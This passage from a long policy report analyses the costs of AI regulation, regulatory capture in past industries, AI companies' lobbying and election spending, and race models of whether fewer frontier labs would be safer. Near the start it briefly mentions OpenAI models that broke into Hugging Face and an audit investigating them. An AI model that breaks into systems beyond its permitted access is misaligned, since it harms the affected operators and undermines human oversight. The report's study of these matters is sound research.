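| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The shares look tiny partly because the memo counts the full purchase price of the chips, which can train many models. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model at the 10^25 threshold at tens of millions of euros. If a developer spent €30 million, the same compliance cost would be about 3% of that, which is eight times the memo's figure but still modest.

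*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors should assess a frontier developer's safety and security practices as well as its systems, and check its safety claims using deep access to non-public information. Such audits would cost more than the outside tests in the memo because they would probably take far more work.

Real investigations can be much narrower. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face took three researchers six days. The investigators worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

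Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly on small classifiers, to see what auditors need. More data and computing power improved bias measurements more than deeper access to the model did. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive for catching a developer that passes off false answers as the model's own. If this holds for larger systems, auditing a hiring tool mainly requires buying data and computing time, while a frontier audit depends more on what the developer lets the auditor see.

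Strong security may cost more than any of this. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company met even the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. The Future Society's memo leaves security out of its total, although the final Act requires it for the largest models. If security takes 50 specialists at $400,000 a year each, it would cost $20 million a year, which is 0.03% of revenue for a developer with $65 billion and 10% for a challenger with $200 million. Some of this isn't a compliance cost, since any company would want to protect a model that cost it hundreds of millions.

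The evidence for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act is thinner. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an anonymous, AI-generated and unverified document, gives a guess of 2,100 to 2,800 hours of compliance work in the first year. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, that is at most $282,000, or 0.06% of the $500 million in revenue at which the full duties begin. Even if the guess were ten times too low, the cost would stay under 1% of that revenue.

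Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a similar duty, a reporting rule. It estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three trade groups said this estimate was far too low.

Fines also give a sense of the scale of compliance costs, because a company that cared only about money would not spend much more on compliance than it expected to save in fines. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York cut its maximum fines to a tenth of what its original law allowed, and that California caps every fine at $1 million.

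The estimates are easier to compare side by side:

| Duty | Who pays | First cost | Later cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk system, five requirements | Vendor | €29,277 per system | Part of this each year | 17% of a €170,000 system |
| EU quality system, 50 staff | Vendor | €216,000–319,000 | €71,400 a year | 127–188% of the same system |
| California opt-out from automated decisions | Business that uses the tool | $21,874–32,810 | 15–30% of this a year | 0.2–0.3% of $10 million in revenue |
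| EU general-purpose duties (draft), 10^25 FLOP | Model developer | €1.0 million | Repeats with each model | 0.42% of investment |
| RAISE Act (unverified guess) | Large frontier developer | 2,100–2,800 hours | 1,200–1,600 hours a year | About 0.05% of $500 million in revenue |

A rule on use imposes the heaviest burden in the table. A small vendor could spend more on its quality system than on building its product, while frontier developers pay about 1% or less. This supports the concern that an expensive use rule can harm small application companies more than release rules harm model developers.

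### A $10 million duty

The frontier estimates leave out or understate some costs, so $10 million is a useful pessimistic figure for a developer's total compliance cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts this year's frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections, partly from a consultancy, of $1 billion to $3 billion per model in late 2027. A $10 million compliance cost is 1% of a $1 billion training run and 10% of a $100 million one. In the entry model, raising the cost of entry by 1% in a market of nine firms drives out no firms, and raising it by 10% leaves about 8.5.

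The final run is only part of what a model costs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If every developer had the same ratio, the duty's $10 million cost would fall to 0.1% of the larger developer's computing costs and 1% of the smaller one's. But a follower can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, so its total is probably closer to the cost of its final run. As catching up gets cheaper, a fixed duty becomes a larger share of a follower's costs.

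### What thirty days cost

A rule that delays a release can cost far more than its paperwork. One way to estimate the cost of delay uses the return investors require on the money tied up in a finished model. At 15% a year, a $1 billion model costs about $12 million for each 30 days it sits unsold. Another way counts lost sales. If a model sells for a year before something better replaces it, and those sales just cover its training cost, a 30-day delay in release loses sales worth 8.2% of that cost.

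| | $1 billion run | $100 million run |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million duty | 1% | 10% |
| 30-day delay, cost of capital only | $12 million (1.2%) | $1.2 million (1.2%) |
| 30-day delay, lost sales | $82 million (8.2%) | $8.2 million (8.2%) |

On either measure, the delay costs the larger developer more than the duty does. The smaller developer loses more from the duty than from the delay, though only slightly more if the delay loses sales. Both lose the same share to delay, so by this calculation delay favours large firms less than a fixed fee does. The calculation leaves out the harm to a newcomer that has no older model to sell during the delay.

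Delay could also cost incumbents a great deal by leaving computers idle. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Idling 3% of that capacity for 30 days would waste about $100 million, though Anthropic would probably use most of the chips for other work.

The main estimates leave out the cost of delay. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for certification has a cost, but they don't estimate it. They also warn that qualified certifiers are in extremely short supply. The Future Society's memo counts the salaries of people who test a model for three to five months, but not the sales lost if the model has to wait for them. Under the lost-sales assumption, a one-month wait would cost the developer of the smallest model in the memo about €5 million, six times the memo's estimate of the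 total compliance cost. A developer could avoid much of this delay by testing during training.

### Has anyone checked afterwards?

Every estimate of a legal duty's cost in the comparison above is a forecast. The EU's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 and New York's law starts in January, so nobody can yet compare those forecasts with what companies spend. The EU figures come from a contractor working for the body that proposed the law, and the best-known challenge to them comes from a think tank that opposed it. The memo on general-purpose models used its low numbers to argue for tougher rules. These interests seem to have influenced which costs each side counted, though they don't make the arithmetic wrong.

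In other fields, compliance costs can move either way. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan never took effect, but complying with it would have cost American power companies much less than officials first forecast, mainly because renewable energy became cheaper. In nuclear power, quality-control requirements have raised the price of concrete by an estimated 23% and of steel by 41%. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, said the EU's privacy law had raised European companies' data costs by 20% relative to American ones. That is closer to the evidence needed for AI rules, though it covers the cost of data, not of compliance work.

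### Will AI do the paperwork?

Some researchers expect compliance costs to fall sharply because AI will do much of the work. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over how much to regulate AI, expect in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI agents will run safety tests, write transparency reports, watch for incidents and correspond with regulators. They propose that a law could take effect only once AI tools can meet its requirements below a set cost, so that startups avoid the early years, when compliance is expensive. The drawback is that a danger might arise before the tools are cheap enough. The title of *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), an article by the Georgetown law professor Ohm, suggests that costs could fall even further, toward zero.

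Early results suggest that automation can reduce the time compliance takes. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes software that turns some of the AI Act's requirements into automatic checks. A manual audit of one chatbot took 72 hours. The software reproduced all the audit's findings in 18 hours, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures it flagged. The checks add about 45 minutes to each new release.

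Other tools still make a fair number of mistakes. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of AI agents on finding compliance gaps in nine systems. The agents scored 0.83 and the best existing method scored 0.53, on a scale where 1 means no missed gaps and no false alarms. A startup that relied on the agents alone would still be taking a legal risk.

Companies can already buy software for some compliance work. *PASTA* (2026) lists one product at $799 a month and another at $170,000 a year.

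If software cut the work of maintaining a quality system by 75%, the same saving as in the chatbot audit, the yearly bill in the EU study would fall from €71,400 to €24,600, because the outside audit would still cost €9,000. In the entry model, a $5 million duty shrinks a market with nine firms and a $2 million entry cost to 4.3 firms. If automation cut that duty by 75%, about 6.8 firms would remain. Automation would therefore help most in the application markets where fixed costs do the most harm, and would hardly change the number of frontier developers.

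This assumes that regulators don't ask for more as each check gets cheaper. Large developers may also be able to use their strongest systems for compliance before anyone else can buy them. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that software can't guard a data centre in person, replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a waiting period. If paperwork becomes nearly free, delay and officials' judgement will account for most of a rule's burden on a newcomer.

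## How often have regulated firms captured their regulators?

Regulatory capture means that firms have steered a rule, or the officials who apply it, towards their own interests. This is a more serious charge than benefiting from a rule, which an incumbent can do without having asked for it. In AI, some critics accuse Anthropic of capture for supporting state safety laws, and others accuse the investors who fund efforts to stop those laws.

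The idea of regulatory capture owes most to George Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he listed four things an industry can want from the state: cash, control over who may enter, limits on substitute products, and help keeping prices up. Stigler thought most industries would prefer control of entry to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the money. For example, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, but the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if it could have kept new refiners from sharing it. The quotas cost each American only about $25 a year, too little for most people to organise against.

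Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks, which were taking freight from the railways in the early 1930s. Every state had a limit, and limits tended to be stricter where rail hauls were short, because the railways were losing short-haul freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The length of rail hauls, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together explained about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

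The same article has evidence that politics can favour small firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Stigler expected this in industries with many firms, because a small firm has more influence in politics than in the market. The size exemptions in state AI laws fit that pattern.

### What would prove capture?

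Stigler thought economists should infer a rule's purpose from its effects, so whoever gained from it had probably wanted it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every rule makes somebody richer, so finding winners isn't enough to show that they wanted the rule.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) defines capture as regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, consistently directs away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, a scholar must give an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, show that policy shifted away from that interest, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

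In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly side with the railways as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it records only the prediction of one lawyer with a stake in the matter, which does not show that the railways captured the commission.

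Defining the public interest is harder still. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed. That doesn't help much with frontier AI, because Congress hasn't passed a law on it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule would leave the public $100 million a year better off, and lobbying cuts that to $40 million. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the rule is still worth having. If lobbying turned the benefit into a loss of $10 million, the capture would be strong, because the public would be better off without the rule. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken a rule or its enforcement instead of using it to keep rivals out. They think most of the plausible cases in recent decades are of this kind.

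Nobody knows how often capture happens, because scholars tend to study the agencies that look suspicious. Case studies in Carpenter and Moss's book found industry influence at several American agencies but complete capture at none. In 2006, the political scientists Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied dozens of federal rules and found that agencies tended to change their drafts in the direction business commenters wanted. That is good evidence of influence but not necessarily of capture, since some of those comments may have improved the rules.

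### Airlines, drugs, smokestacks and aircraft

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) controlled which American airlines could fly between states, on what routes and at what fares. Congress created it in 1938 and let the existing airlines keep their routes. Over the next four decades, the board admitted no new trunk airlines, as the large long-distance carriers were called. A Senate inquiry in the 1970s counted 79 applications between 1950 and 1974. Meanwhile, mergers cut the original 16 trunk airlines to about ten.

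Passengers paid higher fares under the Civil Aeronautics Board's controls. The board had no power over flights within one state, and fares between Los Angeles and San Francisco were about half those on interstate routes of the same length. But the airlines didn't get rich, because they competed by adding flights and meals when they couldn't compete on price. Their planes flew about half empty. When Congress moved to end the controls in 1978, most of the large airlines objected, with United the main exception.

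Carpenter and Moss consider the CAB the American case closest to their standard, but they say that even here proof "remains elusive". Airlines plainly wanted to keep the system. It is harder to show that their pressure, rather than the officials' own belief in orderly competition, decided the 79 applications.

The drug case has less evidence of intent. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within a set time. Amendments passed that year required the agency's approval and proof that the drug worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the decade before to about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated that the law cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

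Some of that fall would have happened anyway. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. If the American number would have fallen as much as the British one without the law, the law cut it by a further half. The law also had benefits, though Peltzman thought they were small. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 older products, it found 1,051 of them ineffective.

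Lacy Glenn Thomas compared American and British firms in 1990 and found that regulation severely reduced research productivity at small American companies. Large ones lost much less, and weaker competition raised their sales enough to offset the loss. Thomas had earlier argued, with Ann Bartel, that large firms used workplace and environmental rules to harm small ones. Carpenter and Moss object that researchers in such studies treat correlation as proof of motive.

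The 1962 US drug law began as Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on high drug prices, which would have made companies license their patents to rivals. The industry got that part removed, then lost control of the rest when news spread that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Drug companies weakened the bill, but the part that later protected large firms came from public alarm. According to Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, the economist Sam Peltzman has since accepted that a rule can improve safety overall and still suit established firms best.

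Pollution rules also favoured large plants. The economist Peter Pashigian found in 1984 that in industries with high pollution-control costs, the number of plants fell and the average plant grew. An engineering rule of thumb explains why. The cost of equipment rises with about the 0.6 power of its capacity, so a plant a tenth the size of its rival would pay about a quarter as much for a filter, or 2.5 times as much per unit of output. Another economist, David Evans, challenged Pashigian's finding, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The plant data also don't show that large firms asked for this advantage.

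One pollution rule does show intent. A 1971 standard limited sulphur dioxide from new power stations, and utilities could meet it by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Eastern coal companies and the miners' union stood to lose business, so they joined environmental groups in supporting a 1977 change that required a percentage cut in emissions whatever coal a station burned. New stations then needed expensive scrubbers even if they used low-sulphur coal, which removed much of the western mines' advantage.

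Aircraft certification went wrong in the opposite direction. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the safety checking of their designs. By the late 2010s, an FAA office of about 45 people was overseeing roughly 1,500 authorised employees at Boeing. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight software that the FAA had not properly understood pushed their noses down. Boeing later paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software. The industry had lobbied for more delegation, which Congress granted weeks before the first crash.

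This weakened safety without keeping competitors out. The FAA certified a new Canadian rival, Bombardier's C Series, in 2016. Boeing sought protection from it through tariffs. The Commerce Department proposed duties of almost 300%, but a separate trade commission rejected them unanimously in January 2018.

| Case | Effect on newcomers | Evidence that firms sought it | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
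| Airline licences | No new trunk airline in 40 years | Strong for keeping the system, weaker for individual decisions | Higher fares |
| Drug amendments | Fewer small innovators | Weak | Fewer useless drugs, but also fewer new ones |
| Pollution rules | Fewer, larger plants | Weak in general, strong for scrubbers | Cleaner air, at an unnecessary cost in the scrubber case |
| Aircraft certification | Little | Strong for delegation | Weaker safety checks |

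### Why licences are easier to abuse than standards

An airline applying to the Civil Aeronautics Board had to prove that the public needed another airline, so a safe applicant could be rejected. Existing airlines could argue that a newcomer would take their passengers. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe and works, but not that the market needs it. It can sell the drug once it is approved, even if that ruins a competitor.

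Control over prices made the difference larger. High fares attract newcomers, so the airlines needed the board to keep them out. Existing airlines received routes automatically, so from the first day they had something to protect, and a vague legal standard let officials refuse newcomers. Safety standards can have some of these features. Setting stricter limits for new factories exempts old ones from those limits, and the scrubber rule required a particular method, whereas a limit on emissions would have let the western mines compete.

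No AI rule now in force in the United States works like an airline licence. The state laws don't let officials refuse a developer on the grounds that the market already has enough models, and no regulator sets the price of a token. A training permit would be more like an airline licence, especially if a developer had to show that its model's benefits justified the risk, because incumbents could then argue that their own models already provided those benefits.

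The aircraft case is the better warning for AI tests, and it is awkward for Amodei, who modelled his plan on the FAA. A regulator with few experts can make developers wait or let them check their own work. Letting them check their own work shortens the wait that Sacks complains about, but it leaves the judgement to the companies with the most to gain from a quick answer. The independent testers in Amodei's plan would be safer than a manufacturer's own staff, though they would still want to be hired again.

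### How AI companies influence policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds three conditions in AI that make capture more likely: fast technical change, officials who know less than the firms, and wealth concentrated in a few hands. In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts what capture would look like in practice. The experts mainly feared that it would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. They were less concerned about barriers to new competitors.

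The experts named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials get | 9 |
| Officials' regard for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These are opinions about how influence works, and the sample is small. Wei and colleagues did not trace any rule from a company's request to the rule's final text, so the study can't show that capture has happened.

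Groups other than AI companies could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator would also face pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching. This would resemble the railways' push to regulate the trucks that competed with them. A rule that reserved legal advice for human lawyers could hurt both the leading AI developers and their challengers.

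### What the companies asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw the licences. OpenAI was then the clear market leader, and many people took this as an attempt to shut out competitors. But the company also said that smaller projects and open-source models below a high capability level should not need licences. Around the same time, *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

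An incumbent seeking protection would have had more reason to want a licence requirement in 2025, when DeepSeek and Anthropic were catching up, than in 2023. OpenAI's move away from supporting licensing could mean that it never wanted a barrier, or that it realised a licence would slow its own releases too. Washington had also turned against regulation by then, which may have mattered more than either.

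Companies have taken clearer positions on the state laws:

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Won changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed; Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Andreessen Horowitz criticised state-by-state rules |
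| RAISE Act (New York) | Said fines in an early version could hurt small companies; supported the final law | Supported the final approach while asking for a federal law | The investors' political network opposed it |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large AI companies wrote the bill for themselves. If it had been a good barrier to entry, they should have wanted it. Their opposition doesn't prove that the bill was harmless to challengers, since the investors who fund challengers opposed it too.

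### The money on each side

Both camps have turned to elections, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national framework that overrides state laws, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the largest donors. Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent nonprofit, which has no other disclosed donor.

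Opposition to regulation therefore comes from a market leader's side as well as from challengers, with much of its money coming from an executive at that company and from investors who hold shares in it. On the pro-regulation side, critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks the spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both camps as one problem, a small group of companies and investors that drowns out everybody else. It puts their combined gifts to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors at over $180 million.

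That sum is more than 600 times the RAISE Act's estimated first-year cost to one large developer, which is $282,000, though the estimate is shaky. Nobody would spend so much to avoid or impose that cost, so the donors must care about what comes next, such as federal law, liability, or the power to block a release.

By November, the two networks and a few smaller groups had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. In June, when the total was around $50 million, Fortune (2026) reported that groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and the other side $22 million.

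More than a quarter of the total went to one primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. An attack like this could still make other legislators reluctant to write AI bills, but that effect would be hard to measure because it is hard to count bills that nobody introduces.

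The networks' win rates mean little. CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held. But White shows that of the 171 contests AI and cryptocurrency groups together put money into, 105 were never in doubt. In the general election, Leading the Future's affiliates lost the race they spent the most on, a South Carolina Senate contest into which they put $4.8 million. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

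### Telling capture from sincere support

A company can support a rule both because it fears a danger and because the rule hurts its rivals. Economists call alliances between principled and self-interested supporters of a rule "bootleggers and Baptists", after bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists favored on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. A company's selfish motive doesn't show that a rule is bad, but it is a reason to distrust the company's advice on the details, where protection from competition is easiest to hide.

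A practical test is whether a company fights for the parts of a rule that reduce the danger or the parts that only burden rivals. In the scrubber case, the eastern coal companies fought for the parts that only burdened rivals. It also helps to know whether people with nothing to gain want the same rule, and whether the company keeps its position when that position becomes costly. A company's willingness to pay isn't enough, since Hviid and Olczak showed that a firm can profit from a cost it bears itself.

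| Position | Who would bear the cost | Signs of sincerity | Signs of self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's support for SB 53 | Mostly Anthropic and other large developers | Most challengers are exempt from the main duties; independent experts recommended something similar | The cost is trivial to Anthropic, and the publicity is good |
| OpenAI's 2023 licence proposal | Developers of the most capable models | It exempted smaller and open-source projects | A licence controls entry, and OpenAI was leading |
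| Anthropic's requests for tighter chip controls and action on distillation | Chinese rivals and American firms that build on their models | American security agencies share the concern | Anthropic bears almost none of the cost |
| Leading the Future's national framework | People the state laws protect, if the federal rules are weaker | Many different state laws do burden startups | Its donors' companies would have fewer duties |

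Anthropic's support for SB 53 looks mostly sincere on this test, partly because the law is too light to be worth capturing. Its requests about Chinese rivals deserve more suspicion, even though the security argument for them may be right. The best evidence of Leading the Future's sincerity would be its support for a federal law with duties as strong as those it wants to override.

So far, companies trying to block rules have had more success than companies asking for them. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after heavy lobbying, New York cut the RAISE Act's fines to a tenth, and Trump rejected a stricter draft of his executive order after Sacks objected. Each looks like corrosive capture, but none meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Newsom and Trump may simply have agreed with the critics, and lighter fines may be better for the public if the original ones would have scared off small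 developers. The companies that ask for rules have won laws that exempt most of their challengers, so those laws are poorly suited to keeping competitors out.

The November elections could change this balance. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes for Congress but thinks the Democrats' large win makes strong AI legislation much more likely. A federal law that gave regulators power over model releases would be worth far more to an incumbent than SB 53, and the companies with the most staff in Washington would have the best chance to shape its definitions, deadlines and exemptions.

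## Would a more concentrated industry be safer?

Some people support a rule even though it might shield the leading developers, because they think a smaller industry would be safer. Whether they are right depends on what "smaller" means. The number of developers at the frontier affects how hard each one races. The gap between the leader and the runner-up affects how long the leader can spend on safety without losing its place. The number of people who can use a powerful model affects how many could misuse it. These quantities can change independently. For example, one company could serve a billion users while ten others kept their best models to themselves.

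### When an extra team adds danger

Most formal work on the number of developers starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI causes a disaster 30% of the time. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

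Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 point to a team's score, so *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The safety level *s* then follows in four steps:

1. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, so each wins 1/*n* of the time.
2. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *sed*/*µ*.
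3. The cut also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it *d*/*n*.
4. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Adding teams does not raise the risk until the total number of teams passes *µ*/*e*, and each additional team after that raises it.

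The answer changes if teams know more. The table shows how the risk changes when the number of teams rises from two to five, using the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| Importance of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 60% | 56% → 72% | 42% → 67% |
| 2 | 0% → 20% | 19% → 44% | 23% → 45% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 3.0% → 1.3% | 10% → 22% |

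Adding teams makes the race safer only if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two once *µ*, the importance of capability, passes about 3.8. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

If every team knows every team's capability, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the teams' enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives an 80% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 gives no risk. Adding teams raises the risk in this case because it brings the top two closer together. Today's labs are probably most like this case, since they can test one another's released models, though not those still in development.

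The model makes two extreme assumptions, that the highest score always wins even by a tiny margin and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) relaxes both. Races are usually safer if a small lead doesn't guarantee victory, and more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Races then tend to be safer when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. The exception is when small leads are nearly decisive.

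### How big a lead?

The market now has few frontier developers and almost no gap between the top two, Anthropic and OpenAI. If the main danger comes from two rivals being closely matched, driving out smaller developers would do little to reduce it.

Players in a laboratory game behaved much as the race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and an unsafe option that was faster and paid more at first but built up risk. Participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and those ahead chose it less often. Their position in the race influenced them more than their attitude to risk. But this finding came from exploratory analysis, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm others.

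A lead can also be dangerous if the follower is hostile enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rival states deciding whether to use a risky technology. A weak or only moderately hostile follower holds back unless it catches up. A bitterly hostile follower that is fairly close to the leader cuts corners to try to gain an advantage, and the risk to both states falls if it catches up. So a policy that keeps a strong, hostile rival just behind the leader could make that rival more reckless.

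### What the newer models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or beat people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the industry's total resources are fixed, having more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of disaster.

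When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes disaster less likely, because firms spend enough of the extra on safety, but if there are more, the risk goes up. A cap on compute could therefore make disaster more likely in an industry that already has few firms.

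*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race between AI labs. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, labs decide how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A lab slows down only if an extra month of delay reduces the danger by more than a threshold that rises with the number of labs.

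| | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule on research spending | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate how the race works and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the model to produce that risk with three labs. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4%.

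Going from three labs to two removes 22 percentage points of risk, about a third of what the common rule removes. A single lab would have the same hurdle as the common rule because it would have no competitors. So in this model, about two-thirds of the safety benefit of going from three labs to one comes from the move from two to one, which antitrust authorities would resist most.

Gan's model also assumes that when a lab disappears, so do its computers. If two labs merged and pooled their computers, the merged lab could develop models faster. Vipra and Korinek similarly object that a few firms with monopoly profits could afford to build powerful models sooner than many firms with thin margins.

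The industry could also slow down without having fewer labs. If every lab published its capabilities research immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs release their work late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Publishing a model's parameters also reveals much less than publishing how to build the next model.

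Even an industry with only two firms can race at full speed forever. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm that pulls too far ahead of safety research exposes both firms to the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

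### Who bears the harm, and who can inspect?

Another argument for fewer firms is that a lab bears only part of the loss it risks. Suppose five labs are each worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would destroy them all. If one lab speeds up and raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it loses $10 billion in expected value, while its four rivals together lose $40 billion, which it ignores. A single owner of all five labs would take the full $50 billion into account.

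A monopolist would have no rival to beat, but it would still ignore what everyone else stood to lose. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a monopolist releases an AI system at the right time for society only if its share of the possible harm equals its share of the benefits. A monopolist that keeps half the benefits but would pay for only a fifth of the harm releases too early. The mismatch could be enormous for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

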